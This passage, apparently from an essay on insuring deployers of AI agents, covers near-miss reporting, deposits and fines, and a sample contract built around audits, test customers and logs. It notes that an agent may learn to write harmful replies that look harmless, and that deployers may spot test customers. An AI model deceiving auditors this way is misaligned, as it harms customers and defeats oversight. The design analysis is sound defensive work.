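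Insurance claims are even less informative. If an insurer covers 30 similar deployers for a year and none has a disaster, the yearly risk for each could still be almost 10%. On a policy that pays up to $25 million, the expected loss could then range from almost nothing to about $2.4 million a year.

The insurer would need to see several disasters, among deployers with good scores as well as bad ones, to learn whether a signal predicts them. For rare disasters it will have to rely on engineers' judgement, as nuclear insurers did in the 1970s, and admit that the score hasn't been tested against claims.

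### Rewards for reporting near misses

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood their instructions, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the other airline.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 so that airlines could learn from one another's near misses. Pilots report to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

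A similar rule could reduce selective recording by AI deployers, because they would risk less by admitting a problem. Trout and colleagues propose an anonymous, voluntary database of AI incidents modelled on the aviation system. They also want governments to change the rules on evidence in lawsuits, so that companies have less reason to hide what they find. This legal change would matter even if an insurer promised not to raise the premium after a report, because the company could still be sued.

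Paying for each report would encourage many trivial ones. It would be better to charge deployers for near misses that an auditor finds first, but not for those they report promptly. The number of reports shouldn't be used to measure safety, since a rise may only mean that staff are more willing to speak up.

The case for such a system rests on an analogy with aviation. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, so it is hard to say how much the reports contributed.

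### Penalties for false data

A deployer that falsifies its data could lose its insurance cover, but this is a weak deterrent if it happens only after a loss, as with the manufacturer ICS. Cancelling a policy can also punish customers for the deployer's falsification, because those harmed by a retailer's agent may get nothing if the retailer can't pay.

The Surat market had a more practical penalty. Most factories paid a deposit of 200,000 rupees, and the regulator deducted a fixed fine from it for every kilogram of emissions that their permits didn't cover. The regulator didn't have to prove bad intent or close a factory for a small violation. An AI insurer could take deposits and deduct fixed fines too, and cancel policies only for deliberate falsification. Even then, it could pay injured customers and recover the money from the deployer, as car insurers must do in many countries. The Surat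 trial supports deposits and fixed fines only as part of the market's whole design, because every factory faced them.

### A contract for the retailer

Suppose the retailer's AI agent has two million conversations a year and its insurance costs $100,000. In this contract, an incident is any reply to a customer that breaks written rules on refunds, privacy or advice. Most incidents don't lead to a claim.

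| Subject | What the contract says | Gaming it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Logged incidents | Each adds $5 to the next premium. | None; this is the reward for greater safety |
| Random sample | An auditor chosen and paid by the insurer reads 3,000 conversations a year from the model provider's records. Each unlogged incident adds $5,000. | Selective recording and reclassification |
| Test customers | Testers hold 200 unannounced conversations a quarter, spread across every channel. | Test detection and unlogged channels |
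| Log | Each entry has a number and a linked code. The insurer assumes twice the usual incident rate in missing conversations. | Tampering and selective recording |
| Guardrail | It must be on, but the retailer gets no discount for a low number of blocked replies. | Loosening the threshold |
| Changes | The retailer reports any new model, threshold or channel within a week. | Reclassification and displacement |
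| Near misses | They cost nothing if the retailer reports them within ten days. | Selective recording |
| False data | The retailer pays a $20,000 deposit and loses it for deliberate falsification. The insurer may cancel the policy but still pays injured customers. | Tampering |

The log and the random sample make up for each other's weaknesses. At a rate of 0.2%, the retailer has about 4,000 incidents a year, enough to measure an improvement precisely, but the retailer controls the log. The auditor's sample is harder to manipulate but would contain only about six incidents. If the insurer used the sample alone and gave a discount for three incidents or fewer, a retailer that hadn't improved would get the discount 15% of the time, and one that had halved its incidents would not get it 35% of the time.

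The charge of $5,000 is high because the auditor reads only 0.15% of conversations. Hiding an incident therefore costs the retailer $7.50 on average, compared with $5 for logging it. If it logs all 4,000, it pays $20,000. If it hides half, it pays $10,000 for the logged incidents and can expect another $15,000 in charges for the hidden ones. Halving the true number of incidents and logging all that remain would cost $10,000.

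The insurer doesn't need to decide whether a missing entry was deliberate. An honest retailer that overlooks a tenth of its incidents would pay about $3,000 a year in these charges on average, which gives it a reason to look for incidents more carefully. Since bad luck could make the charges much larger in some years, the contract should cap the total.

### What the retailer could still do

The retailer could send difficult customers to a phone line staffed by people. If the staff make the same mistakes as the agent, the risk has only moved to a part of the business that this policy doesn't cover. The retailer could also learn to recognise test customers, perhaps because their accounts are new and they never buy anything. The insurer can make this harder by having testers place real orders, though this costs more.

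An agent that has learned to write harmful replies that look harmless is harder to catch. Random sampling ensures that the auditor sees some of these replies, but the auditor still has to notice what is wrong. Checking replies against facts, such as the order history and the refund policy, would catch more mistakes than reading them for tone. Customers' complaints and claims should eventually reveal some of the rest.

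The retailer and the model provider could also cooperate to mislead the insurer. The insurer has some protection because it has its own copies of the test conversations and can compare them with the provider's records. But this comparison would not reveal changes to other conversations.

### Privacy and small deployers

Customers may not want an insurer to read their conversations, which can include addresses, payment problems and medical details. The auditor could work on the model provider's computers and give the insurer only the number and type of incidents. Removing names and addresses would protect customers further, but it could hide important incidents, such as the agent giving one customer another customer's address. Software could instead replace each person's details with a consistent code, so the auditor could still see a mismatch.

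The cost of checking is a bigger problem for small companies. If each test conversation takes ten minutes, the 800 in the contract cost $8,000 a year. The random sample brings the total to $14,000, or 14% of the retailer's premium. For a shop that pays $5,000 for insurance, the checks would cost nearly three times the premium, because the shop would need a sample of about the same size. The chance of finding an unlogged incident depends on how many conversations the auditor reads and hardly at all on how many the shop has.

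Small shops that use the same agent software could share the checks. With 50 shops of equal size, the cost falls to $280 each. A shared sample can find a fault in the common software, but it is poor at catching one dishonest shop. Only about 60 of the 3,000 conversations would come from each shop, so if one shop logged none of its incidents, the auditor would have an 11% chance of finding any of them.

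Sharing therefore makes the most sense when the software company controls the guardrail and the log, and the shops can't change either. For other small deployers, an insurer may do better to charge a flat price with no discount for telemetry. This would remove their reason to game the data, but also their reward for improving it.
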